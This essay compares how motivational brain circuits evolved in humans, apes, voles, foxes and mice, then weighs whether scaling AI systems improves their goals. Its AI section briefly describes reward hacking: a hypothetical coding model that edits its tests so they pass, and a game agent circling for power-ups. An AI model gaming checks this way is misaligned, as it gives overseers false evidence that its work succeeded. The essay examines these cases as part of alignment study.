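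In macaques and people, the gene for the signalling molecule neurotensin is active in the cells that line the fluid-filled space beside the hypothalamus, whereas in mice it is active in neurons. The difference probably arose either before the human and macaque lines separated or in the line that led to mice. In either case, it can't explain why people differ from chimpanzees.

The single-cell studies charted in the review by Littleton and colleagues cover humans, macaques and mice, but no nonhuman apes. Nobody can therefore say how many of the 30 human clusters in the middle of the hypothalamus that have no match in mice are present in chimpanzees. Perhaps all of them are, in which case the hypothalamus may have changed very little in the last six or seven million years. But some of the most important changes may have happened in that period and gone unnoticed, because the methods that would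 reveal them have never been used on the hypothalamus of other apes.

The biggest gap in the evidence about human drives concerns the hypothalamus. It is the structure most directly responsible for hunger, sex, aggression and parental care, but the comparison with chimpanzees is weakest there.

### The size and shape of the striatum

Comparisons with chimpanzees do exist for the striatum. *Morphological and anatomical variations in subcortical anatomy between humans and chimpanzees* (Blostein, Devenyi and colleagues, 2026) compares an average MRI scan of five people with an average scan of 216 chimpanzees. It covers the striatum, along with the globus pallidus, which receives much of the striatum's output, and the thalamus, which relays signals back to the cortex. The last column of the table shows each structure's growth divided by the growth of the whole brain.

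| | Human volume relative to chimpanzee | Human share of the brain relative to chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 3.71 times | 100% |
| Left thalamus | 2.13 times | 57% |
| Striatum | 1.97 times | 53% |
| Caudate (part of the striatum) | 2.34 times | 63% |
| Putamen (part of the striatum) | 1.76 times | 47% |
| Right globus pallidus | 1.52 times | 41% |

The human striatum is twice as large as a chimpanzee's, but its share of the brain is about half as large. Blostein and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two species can't show whether the human striatum is larger or smaller than scaling predicts.

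The growth was also uneven within the striatum. After the team removed overall differences in size and compared the structures' surfaces point by point, much of the caudate's surface was still larger in people, while the putamen's was more alike in the two species. These neighbouring regions serve different circuits. The caudate exchanges signals with the prefrontal cortex through the thalamus, while the putamen is better known for controlling limb and trunk movements, though it also contributes to speech and reading.

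The larger caudate therefore probably has more to do with learning and planning than with new drives. Its enlargement also fits both main theories of brain growth. The caudate forms after the putamen, so Finlay and Darlington's theory predicts that longer development would enlarge the caudate more. The caudate is also part of a circuit with the prefrontal cortex, and Barton and Harvey would expect connected parts to grow together.

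Blostein's group also used scans and test results from more than 800 young adults to look for links with behaviour. They mapped where the shape of each structure varied with scores on 30 measures of thinking, emotion and dexterity, then compared these maps with the map of differences between people and chimpanzees. In the striatum, the areas that had expanded most in people tended to be the ones linked to reasoning and language (a correlation of 0.26). In the thalamus, the areas linked to anger and other negative feelings tended to have expanded least (−0.40). The team concluded that regions serving higher thought had expanded in the human line while regions serving emotion had changed little.

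The data support this only weakly. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation from place to place, and one of −0.40 for 16%. When the team measured how far the surface bulged in or out, rather than its area, the expanded parts of the striatum were linked to emotional measures as well as cognitive ones. Two of the thalamic regions that looked larger in people belong to the limbic system, which is usually associated with emotion. The team also left out the hypothalamus and amygdala, the structures where a change in emotion would be easiest to recognise.

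### Dopamine and other transmitters

A brain structure can change chemically without changing much in size. In *Molecular and Cellular Reorganization of Neural Circuits in the Human Lineage* (2017), Sousa, Zhu and colleagues compared gene activity in 16 brain regions of humans, chimpanzees and macaques. The striatum had more genes with distinctively human activity than any other region, including the cortical regions studied. Some of these genes help make dopamine and were more active in humans.

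Part of the difference came from interneurons, which send signals only to nearby cells. A small number of interneurons express genes for making dopamine, and these cells were more common in the human striatum than in that of African apes. The team also found some in the human cortex but none in the cortex of African apes. These findings suggest that human evolution changed regions beneath the cortex as well as the cortex itself.

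Raghanti and colleagues (2018), in *A neurochemical hypothesis for the origin of hominids*, also found that the human striatum had more dopamine, serotonin and neuropeptide Y, but less acetylcholine, than the striatum of other primates. They argue that this combination makes people more responsive to social cues, and so more inclined to conform, empathise and help others. In their view, natural selection favoured an early form of this combination near the beginning of the human line, long before the brain reached its present size.

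Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens may be more relevant, because this part of the striatum is central to Panksepp's SEEKING system and to what Berridge calls "wanting". *The Nucleus Accumbens and Ventral Pallidum Exhibit Greater Dopaminergic Innervation in Humans* reports that dopamine fibres there and in the neighbouring ventral pallidum are denser in people than in great apes or monkeys. This is the most plausible candidate for a change in motivation itself among the known differences between people and apes in these deep structures.

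The effect on behaviour is much less certain than the chemistry. Dopamine affects how strongly an animal pursues a reward, how quickly it learns and how easily it moves. Denser fibres could affect any of these, or could just keep dopamine at a suitable level in a larger structure. Fibre density also doesn't measure how much dopamine the fibres release or how strongly the receiving cells respond.

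The growth of the caudate is another problem for the social interpretation, which links high dopamine and activity in the lower striatum to behaviour driven by other people, and activity in the upper striatum to behaviour driven by one's own goals. The caudate lies mostly in the upper striatum and is the part that grew most in the human line, so by the same reasoning people should have become more independent. People could have become both more socially driven and more independent, since they are unusually cooperative and unusually good at pursuing distant plans. But if the theory can explain either change, evidence of one doesn't strongly support it.

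Newer data agree with some of the chemical findings. In *Comparative analysis of the cellular landscape in mammalian striatum*, Buyukkahraman, Caglayan and colleagues (2026) measured gene activity in single cells from humans, chimpanzees, macaques, marmosets, bats, ferrets and mice. Interneurons that make acetylcholine tended to be scarcer in humans, which fits the lower acetylcholine in Raghanti's study. But this was only a trend, and no type of interneuron clearly distinguished humans from other primates. The study had only six or seven human samples and four to six chimpanzee samples for each part of the striatum, so it could have missed a modest difference.

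The same researchers also looked for genes whose activity had changed specifically in the human line. They counted a gene if its activity in humans differed from its activity in chimpanzees, macaques and marmosets, but did not differ between chimpanzees and macaques. These genes were more common in spiny projection neurons, which make up most of the striatum and carry its output, than in supporting cells. Many of them affect synapses or the response to neurotransmitters.

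The functions of a few of these genes are partly known. Mice that lack *Tpbg* have movement problems resembling Parkinson's disease. *HRH3* encodes a histamine receptor involved in a mouse version of a tic disorder, and mutations in *UNC80* can cause abnormal movements and intellectual disability in people. This suggests that at least some of the changes concern movement rather than motivation. But the effects of breaking a gene are a poor guide to the effects of making it somewhat more active, and spiny neurons help to select actions of every kind.

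### An interneuron once thought unique to primates

Some differences between people and mice disappear when researchers compare more species. In 2020 Fenna Krienen, who had earlier proposed the tethering hypothesis with Buckner, reported with colleagues that primates have a type of striatal interneuron that mice lack, marked by an active gene called *TAC3*. They found nothing comparable in the cortex. In the 2026 comparison, these cells made up about 32% of the interneurons in the primate caudate and 23% of those in the putamen. Primates seemed to have evolved a new kind of cell in one of the main structures for motivation and learning.

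*Conservation, alteration, and redistribution of mammalian striatal interneurons* (2024) reports instead that the precursors of these cells also appear in pigs and ferrets, which are only distantly related to primates. Mice have them too, but in most of the mouse cells the matching gene is less active and another gene, *Th*, which helps make dopamine, is more active. A few mouse cells still show traces of the original pattern. The cell type therefore existed before primates did, and it has changed most in mice.

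Buyukkahraman and colleagues then found the same interneurons in adult bats, where they made up 11% of interneurons in the caudate and 5% in the putamen. Bats also had two other types that were absent or very rare in every other species examined. One of these made up 30% of the interneurons in the putamen. Nobody knows what it does, but it shows that a mammal can gain or greatly expand a population of striatal cells without evolving anything like a human cortex.

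Eccentric spiny neurons, a less familiar type, are the best remaining candidate for a feature that sets primates apart. They make up a larger share of spiny neurons in all four primates than in mice, bats or ferrets, and the team confirmed the difference between people and mice by counting cells in tissue slices. Their function is unknown, but they are unlikely to account for goals that only people have, because chimpanzees and monkeys also have plenty of them.

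The *TAC3* interneuron seemed new in primates because researchers had compared primates with mice, and studies of other mammals corrected the mistake within four years. Some of the hypothalamic neurons that now seem unique to people may also turn out to exist in other mammals.

### The amygdala

The amygdala contains more than a dozen nuclei, or groups of cells, and they changed by different amounts. The lateral nucleus receives much of the amygdala's information about sights and sounds and is important for learning which of them signal danger or reward. The basal nucleus is closely connected with the prefrontal cortex and striatum. The central nucleus sends signals to the hypothalamus and brainstem that help produce responses such as freezing and a faster heartbeat.

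Barger, Stefanacci and colleagues (2012), in *Neuronal populations in the basolateral nuclei of the amygdala are differentially increased in humans compared with apes*, counted the neurons in four nuclei of the amygdala. They examined brains from people, all the great apes, gibbons and one species of monkey. In apes, the basal nucleus had the most neurons of the four, but in people the lateral nucleus did. The human lateral nucleus had 59% more neurons than expected from how it scales in other primates. Their earlier volume measurements had also suggested that the lateral nucleus is the part that is relatively large in people.

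This evidence is stronger in one respect than the evidence on the striatum, because it compares people with apes and finds a departure from the size predicted from several species. The 59% excess is large, but the predicted value is uncertain because there are few ape species and few well-preserved ape brains.

The lateral nucleus has strong connections with the temporal association cortex, which also expanded greatly in the human line. The two may have grown together because a cortex that recognises more faces, voices and situations is more useful if the amygdala can learn what each of them means for the person. If so, the change mainly affects learning. People could come to fear, or be attracted to, a wider range of things without any new emotional response.

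S.M.'s case fits this interpretation, since she could still panic but had mostly lost the link between what she saw and a fear response. Extra neurons in the lateral nucleus could let people learn to fear more kinds of things, such as an exam result or a letter from the bank. The hypothalamus and brainstem would still respond to these much as they would to a predator.

Neuron counts can't rule out other changes. The central nucleus could have kept the same number of neurons but acquired new receptors or connections, which might make people respond more or less strongly to the same threat. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to compare gene activity in each nucleus of the amygdala between people and apes.

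## How small changes in shared circuits alter what animals want

Measurements of dead tissue can't show whether a new receptor in the amygdala, or denser dopamine fibres in the striatum, would change what a person wants. Closely related species are more informative because some pairs have nearly the same brain but pursue different things. Researchers can alter a suspected cause in one species and see whether that species starts to behave like the other.

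### Voles that bond and voles that don't

Prairie voles, small North American rodents, form lasting pairs. Mates huddle, attack strangers of the opposite sex and raise their pups together. Fewer than 5% of mammal species live similarly. The closely related meadow vole lives alone and mates with several partners.

Prairie voles and meadow voles both make oxytocin and vasopressin, but they differ in which brain cells have the receptors. Prairie voles have many V1a vasopressin receptors in the ventral pallidum, part of the reward system, while meadow voles have few. Oxytocin receptors also differ between vole species. According to *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, prairie voles have more of them in reward areas such as the nucleus accumbens. Montane voles, another promiscuous species, have more in regions that control inborn sexual behaviour,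 including the ventromedial hypothalamus.

Lim, Wang and colleagues (2004), in *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species*, tested whether the V1a difference matters. They used a virus to carry the prairie vole's receptor gene into the ventral pallidum of 11 male meadow voles, which roughly tripled the number of receptors there, to about the prairie vole's level. Another 11 males received a virus with an irrelevant gene, and nine more, in which the injection missed its target, served as a second control group. Each male spent 24 hours with a sexually receptive female. The researchers then tethered her in one cage and an unfamiliar female in another, let the male move freely between them for three hours, and timed how long he huddled with each.

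All 11 treated males huddled more with their partner than with the stranger. So did 12 of the 20 controls, which is no better than chance. The treated males spent no more time with the stranger than the controls did, so they had not become more sociable in general. When the team gave the males a drug that blocks D2 dopamine receptors and repeated the test, the preference disappeared. D2 receptors are distributed similarly in both species. Lim and colleagues suggest that pair bonding evolved when the vasopressin receptor became part of a reward circuit that voles already had.

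The receptor gene is more than 99% identical across vole species, but a repetitive stretch of DNA next to it differs and affects which cells use the gene. Two animals can therefore have the same brain parts and almost the same receptor, and still differ in whether they want the company of a particular mate.

The virus reproduced only one element of monogamy. In a small test with pups, treated males approached the pups sooner and stayed nearer to them, but didn't retrieve them faster or spend more time grooming or huddling with them.

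Later work supports a role for the receptor but suggests that it explains only part of the difference between the species. *Vasopressinergic Neurocircuitry Regulating Social Attachment in a Monogamous Species* recounts that reducing V1a receptors in the ventral pallidum of male prairie voles abolished partner preference. But *Comparative neurotranscriptomics reveal widespread species differences associated with bonding* found that the great majority of the genes it examined were active at different levels in prairie and meadow voles that had never mated. *Individual Variation in Social Behaviours of Male Lab-reared Prairie voles* (Vogel, Patisaul and colleagues, 2018) found that some prairie voles bonded much more strongly than others, but that these differences were not heritable and had little to do with the density of V1a receptors. The mechanism may also be peculiar to voles. Lim's group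 noted that monogamous marmosets and California mice have more of these receptors in the ventral pallidum than their promiscuous relatives do, but *Individual Differences in Social Behavior and Cortical Vasopressin Receptor* concludes that the region doesn't explain mating systems in general.

### Prairie voles without oxytocin receptors

The evidence for oxytocin's role in bonding came largely from drug experiments. Giving prairie voles oxytocin made them bond, and blocking its receptor stopped them. In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used the gene-editing method CRISPR to breed three lines of prairie vole with no working oxytocin receptors. A radioactive tracer that sticks to the receptor showed none in their brains.

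The mutants still formed pair bonds. After a week with a normal partner, males and females of all three lines huddled more with that partner than with a stranger. They also attacked strangers much as normal voles do, except that in one line the males' aggression toward partner and stranger didn't differ significantly. Mutant mothers nursed some of their pups, which was a surprise because mice without the receptor can't release milk, and all their pups die. The vole pups weighed less than normal at weaning, and in one line significantly fewer litters survived.

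Berendzen and colleagues offer two main explanations. The drugs in earlier experiments may have acted on something besides the oxytocin receptor. Alternatively, voles that lack the receptor from conception may develop another route to the same behaviour, perhaps through V1a receptors, which oxytocin can also activate. The team found no rise in either hormone, but could not exclude subtler compensation. *Limbic oxytocin receptor expression alters molecular signaling and social avoidance behavior* gives the second explanation some support. Reducing the receptor by up to 40% in single brain regions of female prairie voles made them avoid other voles, so a partial loss later in life may do more than a total loss from the start. However, that experiment did not test pair bonding. Berendzen's voles also spent a week together, which may have given slow bonders time to catch up, while Lim's meadow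 voles had only a day.

The result undermines the idea that a social drive depends on one molecule. It also makes receptor maps harder to interpret, because if an animal can lose a receptor entirely and still bond, a difference in receptors between two species may have little effect on what they want. The result doesn't contradict the gene-transfer experiment, which showed that adding a different receptor was enough to create a preference.

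### Foxes bred to like people

Whereas the vole studies compared two existing species, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out in 1959 to change a drive by selectively breeding silver foxes from fur farms. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the experiment, which Trut took over after his death. It began with 30 males and 100 females. An experimenter offered each pup food and tried to stroke it every month until it was six or seven months old, and graded the fox's tameness once it reached sexual maturity. In later years only about 4 or 5% of males and 20% of females were tame enough to breed. The foxes spent most of their lives in cages with little human contact, so that the team would not be selecting for the effects of training.

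By the sixth generation, some foxes were so friendly that the team added a new top grade. These "elite" foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, often before they were a month old. Elite foxes made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth and 70 to 80% after 30 to 35 generations. To separate inheritance from upbringing, the researchers swapped newborns between mothers and transplanted embryos. They estimated that genes account for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes respond to people.

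Part of the inherited change affects what a pup can learn. Ordinary fox pups begin to fear unfamiliar things at about six weeks, and tame pups at nine weeks or later, so tame pups have longer to get used to people. Because early learning helps determine whom a young fox treats as a companion, a tame fox's affection for people may be an old social drive directed at a new object.

Belyaev's experiment, often described as turning wild foxes into pets within ten generations, began with farmed foxes. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced them to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders had kept foxes since the late 1800s. A photograph from 1922 shows a breeder holding one in his arms. Belyaev was mostly making existing genetic variants more common, which is much faster than waiting for new mutations.

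Lord and colleagues mainly disputed the "domestication syndrome", the claim that selection for tameness also brings floppy ears, white patches, curly tails and other changes. Several of these traits had appeared on the Canadian farms before the experiment began, and others could have spread by chance in a small population. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* replies that their criteria were too strict. Lord and colleagues do accept the behavioural result, that the tame foxes differ from unselected ones by inheritance.

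These foxes show why it is risky to infer motives from brain size. Belyaev's institute also bred a strain for aggression toward people. Both strains have larger brains than ordinary farm foxes, with similar changes in the prefrontal cortex, although one strain seeks people out and the other attacks them.

In other domestic animals, breeding seems mainly to have changed how easily a drive is aroused. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific opinion on fur farming, cites an experiment in which researchers bred junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, to fear humans less. The birds became calmer and explored less, but stayed as keen to perch and bathe in dust.

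### Fathers in two species of mouse

Deer mice and oldfield mice differ in parental care much as the voles differ in bonding. Deer mice are promiscuous, and the fathers do little for their young. Oldfield mice mate for life, and the fathers build nests, lick the pups and huddle over them as much as the mothers do. Unlike the voles, the two species can interbreed in the laboratory, so researchers can trace the difference to particular stretches of DNA.

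Bendesky, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *The genetic basis of parental care evolution in monogamous mice*, first had deer mice and oldfield mice raise each other's newborns. The pups did not grow up to copy the care they received. They generally treated their own young as their species normally does, except that deer mouse males raised by oldfield parents licked and retrieved their pups even less than usual.

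The team then crossed the species, bred the hybrids with each other and observed how 769 of the hybrids' offspring behaved as parents. Each of these mice had inherited a different mixture of the two species' DNA, so the researchers could look for stretches associated with more or less parental care. They found 12, of which eight had different effects in males and females. Some of the 12 affected several kinds of care and others only one.

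The stretch of DNA with the strongest effect influenced only nest building, and it contains the vasopressin gene. That gene is 2.8 times as active in the hypothalamus of deer mice, which build poorer nests, as in that of oldfield mice. Infusing vasopressin into the brains of oldfield parents reduced their nest building but did not change how they licked, huddled with or retrieved their pups. So the hormone that helps male voles bond impairs nest building in these mice, and differences in how fathers care for their young do not simply reflect the strength of a single "parental drive".

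In *Cellular evolution of the hypothalamic preoptic area of behaviorally divergent deer mice*, Chen, Richardson and colleagues (2025) looked for differences in the neurons themselves. They sorted neurons from the preoptic hypothalamus and its surroundings into 53 clusters. Both species had all the clusters, but the number of neurons differed in four of them. Neurons that make vasopressin or oxytocin were each about 1.6 times as common in the promiscuous deer mouse, which the team confirmed by staining. Oldfield mice had 1.6 times as many neurons of a type that becomes active when house mice encounter pups. These extra neurons may contribute to the oldfield mouse's parental behaviour, but nobody has tested whether changing their number changes care.

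This is evidence against a strict version of Chen and Macosko's idea that new drives need new cell types. The two mice came to behave very differently, yet they have the same types of hypothalamic neuron at this level of detail. A finer classification might still reveal new types.

Oldfield mice have a new kind of cell in their adrenal glands. *Some Mice May Owe Their Monogamy to a Newly Evolved Type of Cell*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, reports that these cells help make a little-studied hormone, 20α-OHP, and probably evolved within the past 20,000 years. When researchers gave the hormone to deer mice, 17% groomed their pups and brought them back to the nest, while none did so without it. Because the cells are outside the brain, even a complete atlas of both species' brains would have missed this cause of parental behavior.

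The two mouse species separated about two million years ago, less than a third as long ago as the human and chimpanzee lines. Mice have far more generations in a million years than apes do, but the foxes changed in ten generations. Human drives have had ample time to change, given enough variation and steady selection.

### Chimpanzees and bonobos

A difference between populations can also be entirely learned. Island and mainland deer mice differ in aggression in the wild, but *Behavioral genetics and genomics* reports that the difference disappeared in offspring reared in the same laboratory. Nobody can run such experiments on apes, so comparisons between chimpanzees and bonobos are much harder to interpret.

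Chimpanzees and bonobos separated between 0.8 and 2.5 million years ago, according to *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Variation as a Proximate Base*. According to *Unpeeling the layers of language*, male chimpanzees compete for rank, dominate females and sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups, while among bonobos the sexes share power, unrelated females form strong bonds, and meetings between groups are usually peaceful. The contrast isn't absolute, since groups within each species also vary a great deal.

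Bonobos have more grey matter than chimpanzees in the amygdala, the insula and parts of the prefrontal cortex, regions that contribute to anxiety, empathy and restraint. These differences could help cause bonobo temperament, but they could also result partly from living in a calmer society, because experience changes the brain. There is no simple hormonal explanation either. *Plasma Testosterone and Androstenedione Levels Follow the Same Sex-Specific Patterns* reports that these two male-typical hormones differ between the sexes in the same way in both species.

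Food may explain some of the difference between bonobos and chimpanzees without any change in drives. Bonobo forests have a larger and steadier food supply, so females can stay together all year and support each other against aggressive males. *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* notes that chimpanzee communities also vary in male aggression and in how much time females spend together, which suggests that ecology affects behaviour directly. But a steady food supply could also have favoured gentler males over many generations, in which case the difference would be inherited.

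Tests in captivity remove the difference in food supply. In *Does tolerance allow bonobos to outperform chimpanzees on a cooperative task?*, one group of bonobos and one group of chimpanzees had to work together for food. The two groups did equally well when the food was easy to share, but the bonobos cooperated better when one animal could take it all. This suggests a difference in temperament, though with only one group per species, the result could reflect the habits of those particular animals.

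### Human social motives

People differ from chimpanzees in at least three social habits. They can live among strangers with little violence, fathers in many societies help raise their children, and adults routinely share food outside the family. Bonobos also tolerate strangers. Fathers' care and food sharing vary with custom, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the drives.

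In 2009 Martin Muller and colleagues compared two neighbouring peoples in Tanzania, the Hadza, whose fathers spend a lot of time with young children, and the Datoga, whose fathers spend little. Hadza fathers had lower testosterone than childless Hadza men, but Datoga fathers did not differ from childless Datoga men. Custom is the most likely reason for this contrast, but it doesn't explain why men can become devoted fathers at all, when male chimpanzees hardly ever do.

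Studies of children come closest to separating inheritance from culture. Katharina Hamann and colleagues reported in 2011 that three-year-olds divided rewards more equally if they had worked together to get them, whereas chimpanzees shared no more after working together. Three-year-olds have already had plenty of instruction in sharing, but Bailey House and colleagues found in 2013 that young children in six very different societies made similar choices about giving up a reward for another child. Their choices diverged only in middle childhood, as children began to behave more like the adults around them. This pattern would result if culture modified an inherited disposition, but it could also arise if parents everywhere teach toddlers much the same thing.

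One bold proposal about inherited change is that humans domesticated themselves. The anthropologist Franz Boas was the first to call people "self-domesticated", according to *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*. The idea's leading advocates today, Brian Hare and Richard Wrangham, argue that later human evolution favoured people who were friendly within their group and slow to lash out. As evidence, Kimbrough, Myers and Robson (2021), in *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication*, list smaller bodies, shorter faces, smaller teeth, less difference between the sexes and smaller braincases. Advocates compare all these traits with the domestication syndrome.

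The hypothesis has to explain what selected against aggression in humans, as the breeder did in foxes. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* compares nine candidates, including women's choice of mates and the need for cooperative partners, and concludes that most fail to explain what stopped violent men from getting their way. Language would have allowed weaker men to plan together and kill a bully at little risk. This explanation is hard to test because nobody knows when people began to speak well enough to make such plans.

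Lord's criticism of the fox experiment weakens the skeletal evidence, since shorter faces and smaller teeth indicate selection against aggression only if tameness produces them. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* attributes the shared traits of domestic animals to disrupted reproduction instead. There are also few cases of self-domestication to compare. *Elephants as an animal model for self-domestication* notes that researchers had proposed only humans and bonobos as self-domesticated species, and suggests adding elephants.

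*Human Social Evolution* contrasts self-domestication with self-control as explanations for peaceful human behaviour. The two accounts place the change in different parts of the brain. If people became less easily provoked, selection probably altered the hypothalamus, the amygdala or their chemistry. If they became better at restraining themselves, the attack circuits could be largely unchanged but controlled by a larger prefrontal cortex. Peaceful behaviour looks the same in both cases. Comparing how strongly the same provocation activates the hypothalamus in people and chimpanzees might distinguish the two accounts, but the experiment would be very hard to do ethically.

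Some evidence points to changes in the shared circuits. People have extra dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens and, according to the study of *Pan* hormones, oxytocin receptors in reward regions where researchers have found none in chimpanzees. The receptor pattern resembles the contrast between prairie and montane voles, and it may help explain why people find company so rewarding. But nobody has tested what these receptors contribute to human attachment, and prairie voles bred without oxytocin receptors still chose their partners.

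## The argument from brain evolution to the goals of AI systems

Evolution greatly enlarged the human cortex, while the drive circuits of people and mice remain recognisably alike. Some people who work on AI see a warning in this. Engineers make AI systems more capable largely by enlarging them and training them on more data, and if brains are any guide, this may do nothing for the systems' goals. The reasoning has five steps:

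1. Cognition grew greatly in the human line.
2. The circuits behind motivation changed little over the same period.
3. This happened because the brain builds the two separately.
4. Trained AI systems have a similar separation between ability and goals.
5. So scaling up an AI system will raise its ability without improving its goals.

Chen and Macosko come closest to making the whole argument, although they think drive circuits are still evolving. Some other writers reach a similar conclusion through different reasoning, and others draw a hopeful lesson from the same facts.

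The conclusion could mean at least three things. Suppose a company trains an AI system to write software by rewarding it whenever a program passes its tests.

- Goals stay fixed: a larger version writes better programs but still aims only to pass the tests.
- Old goals meet new means: the larger version works out how to edit the tests, which the smaller one could not do. Its goal is the same, but the results are much worse.
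- Good goals need separate work: no version comes to care whether its programs are useful unless the developers train for that too.

The first prediction could be good news, because developers could safely enlarge a system whose goals were already good. The third could be true even if goals change a great deal as systems grow, as long as they don't reliably improve. So evidence for one prediction is not necessarily evidence for the others.

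### The three premises about brains

Cognition grew greatly in the human lineage in two ways. Brains began to enlarge about two million years ago. Much later, people began to pass on much more of what they learned, so each generation could build on the last. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the sudden rise in human abilities to the second change. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes a single update. Even if people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. This figure is only illustrative, because a brain update and a generation of selection are hardly comparable units, but culture is clearly much faster.

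The drives had about two million years to change while brains were growing. They have had far less time since culture began to develop rapidly, so the recent past is the best human example of ability increasing much faster than inborn drives changed. But that increase in ability didn't come from a larger cortex. Enlarging an artificial network is more like the earlier growth of the brain, and the evidence that drives stayed the same during that period is much weaker.

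The second premise holds for the parts themselves, such as the appetite neurons that people share with mice. It is much less certain that the parts still respond to the same things, and equally strongly. The denser dopamine fibres in the human nucleus accumbens are one sign of change. Nobody has compared the human and chimpanzee hypothalamus cell by cell, so a difference as small as the one in vasopressin receptors between prairie and meadow voles could easily have gone unnoticed.

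On the third premise, the genetic evidence suggests that the cortex could have grown without the structures beneath it growing too. This explains how human drives could have stayed the same, but not why they did. Selection can change an animal's drives quickly. When breeders selected foxes for friendliness to people, the foxes became friendly within ten generations. If human hunger and fear have hardly changed, the most likely reason is that people whose hunger or fear was unusual left fewer descendants.

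That reason doesn't apply to AI, because developers decide what to select for. A company that dislikes a system's goals can train it differently, and we can't judge how hard that will be from the stability of hunger in mammals.

Human drives may also have changed as the cortex grew. For example, people may have become slower to attack, as proponents of the self-domestication hypothesis believe. Such a change would count against the first prediction but fit the third, because selection would have had to act on temperament as well as intelligence.

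### Where a language model's drives might be

The fourth premise requires an AI system to have something like a subcortex. Developers usually build a language model in two stages. They first train a network to predict a huge amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. Then, in post-training, they adjust it to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Training then makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

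Three things could play the part of the drive circuits.

| Candidate | How it resembles a drive | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | It sends the learner a signal that marks some outcomes as good | It usually stops acting when training ends, and it is itself a product of learning |
| Post-training | It shapes what the finished model tends to pursue | It is a process, and leaves no separate part behind |
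| Written specification | It states what the model should aim for, and developers can revise it | It has an effect only if the model learns to follow it or reads it while working |

The reward model is the closest match in function to a drive such as hunger. But hunger returns every day of an animal's life, and the pleasure or nausea after a meal keeps changing what the animal will eat next. A company normally releases a language model without the reward model, leaving only the habits that the reward model helped to form. The released model can't acquire a craving the way a child acquires a taste for sweets, because it receives no reward when it encounters something new. For the same reason, nothing inside it corrects a habit that has begun to do harm.

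Scaling could also improve how well an AI system applies the goals in a written specification, which has no close equivalent in the hypothalamus. The tongue's sweetness detectors can't tell fruit from refined sugar, however clever the animal is, but a more capable model will probably be better at recognising harm it has been instructed to avoid. Developers would still have to train the model to follow the instruction, since it could understand the instruction without being disposed to follow it.

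An animal's drives and knowledge also depend partly on different cells. Stimulating a few thousand neurons can make a mouse hungry without erasing its memory of where the food is. In a language model, the same weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, hold both what it knows and what it tends to do. *Brain-inspired LLM alignment* describes the "agency" of models after RLHF as "smeared through their weights". It proposes having the language model generate thoughts of about one sentence each, adding outputs that predict several kinds of reward for each thought, and adding a separate function to stand in for the hypothalamus and brainstem.

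Shared weights don't rule out some division of labour inside the network. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network to predict from a language model's internal activity, before the model had written a word, whether it would solve a problem. Fewer than 1% of the model's artificial neurons were enough for the prediction. The researchers then set the most important 1% to zero in a single layer of a model that normally scored 75% on a mathematics test. Its score fell to between 1% and 37%, depending on the layer. Zeroing a random 1% made almost no difference, and zeroing the important neurons in one of those layers barely affected the model's recall of facts.

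Xu and colleagues call these "value neurons", by analogy with the brain's reward system, but "value" means the chance of getting the answer right, not a preference. If the neurons do what the researchers think, the result counts against the fourth premise, because removing them destroyed an ability. The evidence is preliminary, as the researchers say. Some of the neurons they chose may simply have been unusually active, so removing them would disrupt the model whatever they represented.

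Other designs would give AI a lasting drive. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes a separate component that would stay active between tasks and influence whether an AI agent continues, stops or changes what it is doing. So far it has been tested only in a simulation of something like a bacterium, without a language model. Each very simple controller moved a body around a virtual dish. The controller's lifetime ran down 20 times more slowly near food, and when it ran out, a mutated copy of a surviving controller took over the same body. No controller received a reward or an instruction to find food.

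In the first version of the dish, a rough guidance signal already pulled the body toward the food. The controllers evolved to push steadily backward, which kept the body just inside the feeding zone without using its senses. A hand-built controller that steered by its senses did better, but selection hadn't found that solution. In a later version, Shkolnikov swapped left and right in the food sensor. Controllers that could still evolve adapted to the change, while a frozen population steered away from the food. Continued adaptation can therefore rescue a system whose old behavior no longer works, but it may also produce behavior that the designer never intended.

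The fourth premise is therefore false of ordinary language models, at least in the sense the argument needs. Enlarging and retraining a model changes its knowledge and preferences together, so its goals could improve, get worse or stay much the same. Only experiments on models of different sizes, not the anatomy of the brain, can show which will happen.

### Old drives in new surroundings

The second prediction has better support from human history. People still like sweetness, which once led them to ripe fruit and now also leads them to soft drinks. Chen and Macosko compare this with an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game. The system drove in circles collecting power-ups, which earned a higher score than finishing the race.

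The score in the boat game was a poor measure of racing from the start, and the system exploited it during training, where the designers could see the problem. But a taste for sweetness worked well for people's ancestors and became a problem only when sugar became cheap and plentiful. Testing is much less likely to reveal a fault of that kind, because the harmful option doesn't exist yet.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects something similar to happen with advanced AI. *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) starts from natural selection rather than brain anatomy. Selection favoured people who passed on more of their genes, but they evolved hunger and sexual desire, not a wish to pass on genes. When people became able to understand how these drives were connected to reproduction, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex for the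 sake of their genes.

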